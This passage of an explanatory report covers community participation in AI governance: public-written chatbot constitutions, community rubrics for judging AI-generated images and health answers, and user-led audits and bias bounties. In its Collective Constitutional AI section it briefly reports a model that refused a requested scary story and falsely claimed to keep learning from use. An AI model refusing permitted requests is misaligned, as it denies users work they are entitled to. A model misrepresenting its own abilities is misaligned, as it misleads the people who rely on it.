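The researchers compared their list of rules with those that Anthropic had published for Claude, DeepMind for its chatbot Sparrow, and Meta for Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories, so the 38 STELA rules produced 47 codings. The table shows each category's share of the codings for each list.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
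|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble (admits uncertainty, doesn't presume) | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Considerate | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest (doesn't deceive or misrepresent itself) | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Formal | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.1% |
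| Respects human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Deferential (puts humanity's interests first) | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of codings | 82 | 24 | 15 | 47 |

The participants wanted even-handed, well-sourced answers that gave enough context. African American participants discussed a conversation in which the chatbot blamed the under-representation of Black people in technology on unequal access to computers. One called this "partly correct" but said it left out that states don't give Black schools the same services. A Latino participant complained that chatbots dwell on the negative side of some cultures, and thought it would be very strange for an answer about the United States to bring up gun violence in the same way.

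The groups also differed. Four of the women's 21 codings were for consideration, compared with none of the Latino groups' 21. The women thought an answer about the wage gap overlooked women who can't have children or don't want them. The African American groups produced a rule against inferring race from skin colour, and the Southeast Asian groups produced one against denigrating a people's customs. But one extra coding changes a group's percentages by three to five points. The differences may also come from the conversations rather than the people, because each group read conversations about itself.

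### What the percentages measure

The choice of conversations probably affected the main comparison too. People who have just read a series of answers containing subtle stereotypes are likely to ask for impartiality. They are less likely to ask for rules about weapons or AI taking power, because they saw no examples of either. The Latino groups' distinctive rule, to avoid the term "illegal aliens", is close to an example that an expert gave the researchers before the sessions.

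The categories exaggerate the gap in impartiality. One STELA rule in that category forbids prejudice against people because of their racial, ethnic, cultural or religious group. Claude's list had much the same rule, which was to choose the response that was "least discriminatory" on grounds including language, religion and political opinion. But the coding scheme treats freedom from discrimination as a human right, so this rule didn't count towards impartiality, and Claude's list scored zero in that category.

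Claude's list also repeated some rules, especially about harmlessness, while the STELA team merged similar ones. But merging across groups doesn't explain why so few of the STELA rules concern harmlessness. Counting each rule once for every group that raised it gives a total of 99, of which 8 per cent concern harmlessness and 18 per cent impartiality.

The STELA researchers say that their process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants didn't have to agree with one another, use the chatbot or propose rules. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tried to give participants more control. In its pilot, MIT students and professionals from India chatted freely with a history tutor, labelled the values they noticed in its answers, and then discussed the labels. The students described one answer about Thanksgiving as "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American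 viewpoint". A team looking for a single rule could easily lose that range of views. But participants found labelling hard, and some wrote labels like "introduction" and "conclusion" instead of values until the researchers improved the training. The pilot also didn't set out to recruit marginalised people.

Bergman and colleagues don't report training a model on their rules. They leave open whether human raters could apply the rules consistently, and whether the rules would prevent more harm than those written by developers. One rule calls for several perspectives on political issues, but also for a clear note when one side has a much stronger factual basis, and raters could easily disagree about when that is the case. According to a second expert review, some of the participants' wishes conflicted with human rights or legal standards. The team left this review out of the published rules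 because it wasn't meant to represent the participants, so a developer would still have to resolve those conflicts.

### A cross-section of Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on rules from the public (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools didn't let them select by race. They also screened out people who hadn't recently read about and discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without the screen had produced a lot of spam.

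Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules on Polis, an online tool, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant proposals. The moderators also removed rules that this kind of training couldn't implement, such as one telling the AI to report illegal activity.

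The software then sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus = *p*₁ × *p*₂

If 95 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and fail, because the cut-off was about 0.723. If the first group were twice as large as the second, the statement would fail despite the support of about 87 per cent of all voters. The researchers chose the cut-off to get as many distinct ideas as Claude's existing list contained. They merged and reworded the statements that passed into 75 principles.

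Anthropic trained two models using Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI compares pairs of answers against a set of principles and training favours the better one. The models differed only in their principles. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

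This shows that a company can train a model on the public's rules without making the model worse, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it follows those rules. A later paper on such lists of rules, *C3AI* (2025), noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

Some differences between the models suggest that voters hadn't foreseen the effects of their principles. One principle favoured the "least scary" response, and the model refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. Another favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was continuously learning and that more data made it smarter. The other model correctly answered that its knowledge didn't change through use. Voters might have rejected or narrowed both principles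 if they had seen sample conversations, as STELA's participants did.

### What a cross-section gains and loses

A cross-section has a stronger claim to legitimacy, because a chatbot's rules affect everyone who uses it. Each voter counted equally, and the researchers didn't have to decide whose history of marginalisation entitled them to a place. One person's opinion also matters much less among 1,002 people than in a group of nine.

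The vote supports one of STELA's findings too. The public's principles also emphasised objectivity and impartiality more than Claude's did, although nobody had shown the voters conversations about stereotypes. Claude's list therefore does seem to have neglected impartiality. But the vote weakens Bergman and colleagues' tentative explanation that marginalised people want impartial chatbots because others so often dismiss what they know. Americans in general seem to want impartial chatbots as well, though they may mean something different by "impartial". The public's list asked for "all sides of a situation", whereas several STELA participants objected to treating one culture as the norm.

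The drawback is that a small group can lose every vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus formula is meant to protect small groups, but it protects only people who vote alike on enough issues for the software to identify them as an opinion group. Suppose there are two opinion groups, benefit claimants make up 5 per cent of each, and all of them reject a rule that 90 per cent of everyone else supports. Agreement in each group is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and 0.855 × 0.855 is about 0.731, so the rule still passes.

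A rule that matters only to claimants would have the opposite problem. Most voters would know little about it and might well press "pass", which lowers the score as much as voting against it.

The results partly fit this pattern. The organisers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and one about respecting non-Western perspectives. Neither is among the final 75 principles, while Claude's list had four about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. But the public's list included making responses accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Claude's didn't specifically mention. A cross-section may be willing to help a minority when the help is uncontroversial. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their analysis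 can't show whether marginalised voters wanted something different.

### Rules for one community at a time

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later let particular communities write their own rules. CIP's *Community Models* describes a version of the same voting process for any group that wants it. The software applies the community's rules without retraining a model. It checks each question against the rules, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the rules and revises it before the user sees it.

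One of the groups was the Second Life Project, for people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members pointed out that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so standard advice to talk to someone can be risky. Their rules required the chatbot to always recommend legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks that an outside panel of experts would probably have missed this, and that a cross-section of the public would surely have struggled too. CIP describes two other groups. Sri Lankan journalists wanted technology policy explained in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted the chatbot to warn about ethical red lines and to offer local solutions before outside ones.

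All three groups finished their rules and got a working chatbot, but they didn't use it much. Individuals could usually explain what they wanted to an ordinary chatbot and get it. CIP concluded that shared rules are more useful for systems that people can't adjust for themselves, such as a hospital's triage software or a court's case management. By that reasoning, the claimant needs a say over the benefits office's chatbot more than over one on her own phone. CIP also found that people easily agreed on being fair or respectful but struggled to describe what that meant in practice. It now suggests starting with specific cases where existing models fail. STELA started with conversations, which may be why its participants gave such specific reasons.

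### Who writes the rules now

Developers have since replaced the rules that these studies used for comparison. Anthropic's current document for Claude came out in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people and "several Claude models" among its authors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external contributors in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergymen. Anthropic's outside advisers included specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. This is expert review, closer to Dare and Gambrill's work in Allegheny County than to the vote or the focus groups.

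Anthropic also said it hoped an outside community would emerge to critique such documents. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, offers such a critique and urges the company to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. By contrast, the STELA participants' list has no rules in the human rights category, though the conversations they read gave them little reason to raise the subject.

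OpenAI reports wider public input into its equivalent document, the Model Spec. Any employee can propose changes, and staff from across the company approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also takes public suggestions and has run surveys. In the largest exercise it describes in detail, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

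The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's regardless of the document's content. Participants also had to read English, which excluded many people whom chatbots serve badly. Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. STELA's participants didn't get to check the wording either, but outside experts did.

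The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five underlying values and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the spec and limits how developers and users can direct the model.

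Both companies now rely more on explaining values than on listing separate rules, so they have less use for a list like STELA's and more use for the reasons behind it. A developer could use the scholarship conversation to explain why a chatbot should be careful about telling people they don't qualify for something, and participants could check whether the explanation was right.

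## Turning community judgements into tests of AI models

A developer may agree that a chatbot should be careful about telling people they don't qualify for something, but it still has to check whether its next model is careful. Companies release new models several times a year and can't convene a panel of claimants for each one, so they need a test that captures what the panel would say and can be run without the panel.

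### From a complaint to a score

Suppose claimants complain that a benefits office's chatbot is too quick to say no. To build a test, the office first shows them a few dozen of the chatbot's answers and asks which are acceptable and why. Their reasons help identify what the test should measure. For example, claimants may accept a refusal but object when the chatbot rules on a case without seeing the file. Someone then turns the reasons into rubric items that a stranger could apply, such as "The answer says who can make the decision". People or another AI model score new answers against these items. Finally, claimants judge some of the new answers without seeing the scores, and the office compares their judgements with the scores. If they often differ, either the items or the scorer needs fixing.

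Companies that pay people to judge a model's outputs usually involve them only in the scoring, after staff have written the criteria. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, involved people earlier. The researchers wanted to test whether AI-generated images of objects were "culturally appropriate", and they let participants define that term and help choose the criteria.

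### Canes, drums and snake boats

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, worked with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. For each community, team members who belonged to it chose two objects. The objects for the blind and low-vision community were a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes by touch. Tamil Nadu's were the mridangam, a two-headed drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds. Kerala's were the kasavu saree, an off-white saree with a gold border, and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat known in English as a snake boat.

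In online workshops of about an hour, held between December 2024 and April 2025, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs of each object. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, then listed what a good picture must include. Blind participants worked from written descriptions and brought a partner, usually sighted, to discuss the images with. British participants received £75 each and Indian participants 500 rupees, which is less than £5.

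The researchers turned the remarks into 48 yes-or-no criteria across the six objects. Most require that the object work or that a viewer not mistake it for something else. For example, the mridangam needs leather straps along its body because players use them to tune it. Blind participants disliked canes that looked like wooden walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use. An image passes only if it meets every criterion for its object.

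To see what the communities had added, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write rubrics for the same objects. Its saree rubric was close to the Kerala participants', except that it allowed silk. Its notetaker rubric required a screen "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Its cane rubric required a red band, which often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind, and its mridangam rubric left out the black disc on each drumhead that gives the drum its tone. Participation therefore added far more for the notetaker than for the saree. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a few community members to check a machine-written rubric first, and running full workshops only if they find serious mistakes.

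A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but even an accurate picture of an object may not show it the way the people who use it want others to see it. Real notetakers may have a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, and blind participants consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard, partly because they wanted more public investment in accessible technology. The finished rubric still accepts either. A yes-or-no criterion could have banned the ordinary keyboard, but it couldn't record a preference for the braille one.

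The researchers then checked the rubrics by applying them to the workshop images. The results matched the majority judgement of participants for more than 80 per cent of the images. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because they had written the rubrics from those same judgements. The rubrics were also stricter than participants for five of the six objects. For example, a majority of participants accepted four of the 16 snake boats, but only one passed the rubric. The researchers had counted "needs improvement" as acceptance, which explains part of the gap. The rule that an image must meet every criterion probably explains some of the rest. The snake boat has ten criteria, and an image with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each would meet all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

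The researchers then used five image generators to produce 300 new images, 50 of each object. A researcher who had run the workshops scored them by hand. Forty per cent of the canes passed, but only 8 per cent of the notetakers and none of the snake boats. The best generator, OpenAI's GPT Image-1, got nine out of ten canes right, and newer generators may well do better. But the test was lenient, because the researchers gave the weaker generators detailed English descriptions of the Indian objects, which DALL·E 3, another of the five, had produced automatically. They did this because Stable Diffusion 3, when given only the objects' names, had produced unrelated things such as food and buildings.

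### What an agreement rate hides

Scoring by hand is slow, so GPT-4o also scored the 300 images using the communities' rubrics. It agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88 per cent of the images, depending on the object. But two judges who both fail most images will often agree even if neither looks carefully.

Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Birhane's team used to check its coders, corrects for this:

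kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, an automated judge and a community panel each pass 70 of 100 images and give the same verdict on 80. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would both have passed 49 per cent of the images (0.7 × 0.7) and both have failed 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

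Johnson and colleagues' published rates are enough to work out an approximate kappa for each object.

| Object | Researcher passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 0.40 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 0.14 |
| Snake boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0 |

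The agreement rates for the cane and the snake boat are almost the same, but GPT-4o was fairly useful for judging canes and no use for judging boats. The researcher passed none of the 50 boats, so failing every one would have given 100 per cent agreement. GPT-4o passed eight or nine.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it counts every disagreement equally. In the invented case, the judge passes 10 images that the panel fails, and fails 10 that the panel passes. Suppose the panel failed 30 images, 20 for small mistakes such as the wrong shade of gold and 10 because they were demeaning. The judge might catch all 20 small mistakes and pass all 10 demeaning images. Kappa would still be 0.52, the same as if the judge had caught every demeaning image and missed 10 small mistakes. A developer who looked only at kappa could therefore release a judge that passes all the demeaning images. The developer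 would do better to ask the panel which failures it minds most, and report separately how many of those the judge passed.

Something similar happened with the notetakers. GPT-4o passed about ten of the 50 images, but roughly seven of those broke the rubric. One criterion was that any braille shown must be real braille, with dots arranged in proper cells. The researcher marked 10 per cent of the images as meeting it, while GPT-4o marked 66 per cent. A sighted viewer might not notice fake braille, but anyone who reads braille would recognise it as gibberish. By contrast, GPT-4o was right 98 per cent of the time about whether a cane had any white on it. Johnson and colleagues found that many of the criteria GPT-4o assessed poorly were especially important to participants.

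Some of the rubric's difficulties were unrelated to GPT-4o. A photograph can't really show whether a drumhead is goatskin. When a colleague who hadn't been at the workshops scored the canes by hand, the scores matched the first researcher's for only 64 per cent of them. The two also often disagreed about whether a saree had "heavy embellishments". The first researcher remembered that participants didn't mind a patterned border and objected only to decoration on the rest of the cloth, but the rubric didn't include this distinction.

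### A health benchmark in three Indian languages

Answers to health questions are harder to score than an image of a drum, which is right or wrong in most respects, and someone also has to decide which questions to ask. Many medical benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, come from professional exams. Samiksha started with Indian health charities and chatbot users instead. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes its first trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The partners were Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for digital work such as recording and translating speech.

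The team first interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations working in health, four of which already ran chatbots. It had hoped the representatives would write example questions and answers, but they were too busy, so it asked for conversations of about an hour each instead. The organisations weren't paid. The representatives described what people ask about and what makes a good answer, and the team used this to draw up eight topics, including maternal health and the care of older relatives, plus a category for everything else.

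Fifteen of Karya's workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions, earning 10 rupees for each. A Hindi speaker asked what to do when older women at home say a baby should be breastfed straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. An exam question would be unlikely to mention the older women, though the person asking has to deal with them. A Kannada speaker with dengue asked whether eating papaya leaves would really help.

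The writers were a narrow group. All were between 19 and 36, all but one had studied at university, and all used chatbots regularly. Younger adults therefore wrote all of the benchmark's questions about looking after elderly parents. The team's examples also influenced the writers, and one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues add that invented questions tend to be less urgent than real ones.

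Workers also translated 260 real questions from a working chatbot's logs into the three languages, but the team left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation. One was about how to take "the shadow pill", probably a literal translation of Chhaya ("shadow"), a contraceptive pill distributed by India's government.

Sarvam-M (from an Indian company), Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the 810 questions. A group of 23 workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated whether each answer was clear, helpful, accurate, and complete without being long-winded, choosing "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each quality. They recorded a voice note explaining each rating. They also compared answers in pairs and chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M did the same ratings.

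The automated judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. People gave much more varied ratings and marked answers down for missing information and small factual errors that the judges overlooked. The correlation between people's scores and either judge's was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while the two judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since disagreement among the human raters or the narrow range of the judges' scores could also produce a low correlation. But a developer who saw only the automated scores would have thought all three models were doing very well.

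The workers had limits as judges too. They said they found accuracy hard to assess, even though the team had asked only for their general impression. A wrong answer about papaya leaves could have scored well if it sounded confident and friendly. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety.

### What drops out on the way to a rubric

Besides those four qualities, the health organisations had wanted a chatbot to start by asking for missing details, to reassure without giving orders, and to take into account that patients' families may have views about their treatment. The trial tested only single answers, so a chatbot that asked a question first could not have used the reply. The team reduced the organisations' advice to four criteria that an engineer could have written without interviewing anyone, so the community had much more influence over Samiksha's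 questions than over its standards.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes a woman who writes to a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail but asks what she can do to be safe. The chatbot replies in English, citing the law on domestic violence and telling her she can apply to a magistrate. A rater using the Samiksha criteria could fairly mark this reply clear, accurate and concise. An answer based on a helpline counsellor's experience offers her the chance to talk to someone first and gives her a confidential number that is open all day. Another answer explains that a protection order is different from sending her husband to jail, which is what she most needed to know.

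Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, think that some qualities don't belong in a rubric. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records that somebody closed one eye, and a thick one explains that he was signalling to a friend. The team, at Google Research, held workshops of about four hours with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants discussed images that AI had generated from prompts they had suggested from their own lives, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore.

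Some complaints were about simple factual errors, such as the wrong shape for the Lotus Tower in Colombo. Others were about missing features, such as beaches in Sri Lanka, or wrong details, such as a sari from the wrong region. Others depended on knowing how people behave. One participant pointed out that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. Another said that women go to the Press Club to protest, but the women in the image were dressed as if for a picnic. A developer could write a criterion for each of these, but it would apply to hardly any other image. Several participants couldn't say exactly what was wrong and used phrases like "there's a vibe".

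The workshop participants' sense of what was wrong is real knowledge, but it is hard to check. An outsider can't tell whether a judgement comes from thirty years in Lahore or from a passing mood. The workshops partly addressed this by having participants explain their judgements to neighbours who knew the same places, which a survey with a five-point scale doesn't do. But nobody can repeat a four-hour conversation for every new model.

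Rubrics also fail in a simpler way. A Pakistani participant objected that every man in the images had a beard. Many Pakistani men do have beards, so no single image was wrong, and a rubric that scores one image at a time would pass them all. A test could catch the problem by counting beards across a hundred images, but only if someone had noticed that the complaint was about the whole set.

The criteria from a project on justice without punishment may have the opposite problem of being too specific. *AI for Abolition?* (Wang, Epps and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on interviews with nine American practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who have done harm and people who have suffered it. Six of the nine also joined a group session, where they checked the researchers' findings and imagined tools that might help them. The researchers drew up six principles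 and turned them into 12 questions for rating a model's answers. One question, based on the principle "Violence creates more violence", asks whether the answer avoids words such as "punishment", "shame" and "should".

A rater can apply that easily, but an answer could avoid all three words and still recommend throwing someone out of their home. Another question is whether the model encourages practitioners to notice if their nervous system is calm. That makes sense for a conversation after a painful meeting, which is one of the uses they wanted. But they also wanted help with agendas and emails, and a good agenda would lose marks on this question. Wang and colleagues planned to try the questions on four AI systems but reported no results, so nobody yet knows how much this matters.

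### One rubric for a divided community

Participants in the image workshops disagreed about the appropriateness of a third of the pictures, and of well over half of those showing pallanguzhi. Johnson and colleagues therefore left out any criterion that people seriously disputed. One was whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. For a deafblind person, the tape may be the most important thing about the cane, because it shows drivers and passers-by that she can't hear them. The researchers recognise that dropping disputed criteria risks favouring the dominant view.

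Leaving disputed details out of a rubric is reasonable for most features of an object. A mridangam without its black discs is wrong whoever is looking. This works much less well for pictures of people, where the disputes are often what a test most needs to capture. In Pakistan, one of Qadri and colleagues' participants wanted women shown in traditional dress because most women wear it. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could be of a woman from "a modern society". Some wanted stray cats and electricity poles left in street scenes, and suspected that an ambassador would want them taken out. A rubric that left out everything these people disagreed about would measure little of how the model shows Pakistan.

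The proposal for one picture in four is good, and a developer could test for it by scoring the range of images in each set, without choosing between the two participants' views. Samiksha's organisations disagreed in a similar way. One favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers tended to prefer short answers, and patients longer and gentler ones. The team merged these preferences into a single rubric, but it could have kept two and reported each model's scores for health workers and patients separately. A charity building a chatbot for health workers would learn more from the health workers' score than from an average of both.

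Separate scores don't help when a single answer has to serve everyone. If half the panel thinks an optimistic answer is kind and the other half thinks it is a lie, the developer still has to choose. Publishing the split would at least let users see that the developer made a choice. But it would also require larger groups than Johnson's, which had eight to ten people each, because one person changing her mind would move the result of a group that small by 10 percentage points or more.

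### Whether developers use these tests

Researchers at Google and Microsoft carried out much of this work, but neither Qadri's team nor Johnson's reports that a product changed as a result. Johnson and colleagues warn that participants may not benefit from their work, and accept that workshops like theirs couldn't cover the thousands of communities a general model affects.

Samiksha has come closest to influencing a developer. The Collective Intelligence Project says Samiksha now has more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, covering six subjects, and over 100,000 human ratings. Microsoft gives a slightly lower figure of more than 20,000 data points. The partners also showed a sample of the ratings to experts, who reportedly agreed with the community's raters, though the Collective Intelligence Project gives no agreement rate or kappa.

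In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of how well models handle farming and legal questions in India. Two Indian non-profits, Digital Green and Adalat AI, are providing expertise. Anthropic said the work would inform how it improves future models, and BestMediaInfo reported that the company plans to publish the tests. Outsiders could then check them, but models may score well partly because the questions were in their training data. These are still plans, and there is no mention in the announcements of a poor score changing a model or delaying a release. Developers are not obliged to run the tests or act on the results.

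Organisations that choose between models may have more immediate use for these tests. Wang and colleagues intend to pick the simplest and most accessible model that meets the justice practitioners' standards, which doesn't require any developer's cooperation. A health charity could do the same with Samiksha, but it would need to choose its scorers carefully. Human raters preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o's scores favoured Sarvam-M's, so a charity that used GPT-4o to save money would have chosen a different chatbot from the one people liked best.

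## Audits carried out with affected people

Samiksha's raters could say that an answer was unclear, but not that the organisers should have been checking something else. In some audits, the people a system affects also choose what to look for. This matters because auditors seldom find a fault they haven't thought to test for. According to AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Twitter had apparently tested the software that cropped photos in its feeds for racial and gender bias before releasing it, and found none. Users then noticed that it seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones.

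### Who decides what to test

If the benefits office hires an auditing firm, the firm will probably compare error rates for men and women and for migrants and citizens, as it does for other clients. It will probably look at people who move often only if somebody suggests it. A complaints page would let a claimant report that officials investigated her after she moved, but one report can't show that the move was the reason, and the office could apologise and close the case. A tenants' association could collect sixty such cases and decide that the audit should test whether moving prompts investigations. It could then have a statistician do the technical work, including identifying the data needed, and press the office for that data.

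In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to give people without technical training more of this control. They asked 17 such people to audit Perspective, software that scores online comments for toxicity. Each participant labelled some comments, and a program estimated how that person would label many more, which showed where the participant's judgements differed from Perspective's scores. The participants found problems that formal audits had already reported and others that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

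### Bias bounties

A bias bounty offers prizes to people who find unfair treatment in a system, much as software companies have long paid outsiders to find security holes. Twitter ran one on its cropping software in 2021. AVID reports that people with no expertise in machine learning have submitted successful entries, but that this is rare because most users lack the skills, time and resources to investigate a system properly.

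For *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ+ people in the field, held a workshop to ask what its community wanted from bias bounties. Participants criticised the bounties and tried to redesign them. They raised objections that a bounty entry could not contain, questioning who owned the bounties, what the prizes encouraged and whether bounties worked at all. The paper recommends that communities own the bounties and that companies also use other methods, such as designing systems together with the people affected.

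A bounty's entry form was too limited for the workshop's participants. If a company offers a prize for finding faults in software that guesses people's gender from photographs, an entrant can win by showing that it misjudges trans women, but not by arguing that it shouldn't guess anyone's gender. Prizes are also a poor form of pay. If 200 people each spent ten hours competing for a total of $7,000, they would earn an average of $3.50 an hour, and most would earn nothing. The participants knew more about AI than most queer people do, so they can't speak for all queer people, but their expertise makes it harder to dismiss their doubts as a misunderstanding of how bounties work.

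Later work has addressed the same problems but hasn't solved them. *WeAudit* (2025), a study of how users and developers can audit generative AI together, calls for research and policy on the power imbalance between them. *Common Ground* (2026), a set of workshop materials, describes communities that gather their own evidence, including a benchmark of anti-LGBTQ+ bias based on a community survey. A community that owns its evidence can choose when to publish it but still can't force a company to make changes.

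Reports from outsiders can help people inside a company who already want a change. Deng and colleagues studied 12 practitioners who had tried involving users in audits (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2022). Three had done so on their own initiative, to strengthen their case for fixing fairness problems. Such reports could have helped the engineer in Widder's study whose colleagues said nobody had asked for other skin colours.

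### Disabled people question a chatbot

A group can also recognise faults that an automatic filter would miss. In *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues, most of them at Google, held 19 focus groups with 56 people with disabilities. Participants asked a chatbot about disability, then discussed and annotated its answers. They rarely called an answer blatantly offensive, and more often recognised stereotypes they knew from the media and their own lives, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or the able-bodied person who comes to the rescue.

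A filter that searches for insults would probably approve a reply congratulating a wheelchair user on her courage in going to the shops. Participants often blamed the training data and suggested training the model on material that portrays disabled people more favourably. They were well placed to identify the stereotypes, but less well placed to know where the model had learned them.

Participants had to read such answers, which may be wearing for anyone who has heard the same things from strangers for years. The focus groups at least let them discuss the answers with others. Organisers can reduce the strain further by letting people choose their topics and stop without losing pay, and by leaving the crudest abuse to automatic filters, which are fairly good at catching it.

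Researchers have since described harms that even willing participants would struggle to report. In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri reviewed earlier studies and identified three kinds of harm particular to disability. One is being unable to check a system's output. A blind person who relies on software to describe a photograph may never learn that the description was wrong, so a count of users' complaints will miss many of these mistakes.

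### Eticas and the insurance camera

Eticas, an auditing organisation in Barcelona, works with organised groups. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum describe its method and criticise bounties for shifting the burden of auditing on to individuals, who may not be able to build a case from their experience. In Eticas's method, the auditor and the community choose a system together, study how it works and whom it affects, and check what data they can legally get. They then design the tests, collect and analyse the data, and recommend changes. Eticas advises them to agree from the start on how they will use the results, such as in a lawsuit or a campaign.

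The three cases in Galdon-Clavell and colleagues' paper involve communities to "different degrees". One is an audit of Azul, a tool on the Spanish website of the insurer Zurich. Azul uses a webcam view of a customer's face to estimate their age, body mass index and whether they smoke, then suggests a price for life insurance. For Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023), Cedown Jerez, an association that supports people with Down's syndrome, helped to recruit 20 people with the condition. Those participants and 20 people without the condition tried the tool and recorded the results.

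| | With Down's syndrome | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 12 and 8 | 9 and 11 |
| Real ages | 19–32 | 19–32 |
| Ages estimated by Azul | 5–39 | 19–47 |
| Average error in age | 7.19 years | 4.45 years |
| Average error in BMI | 3.82 | 2.98 |

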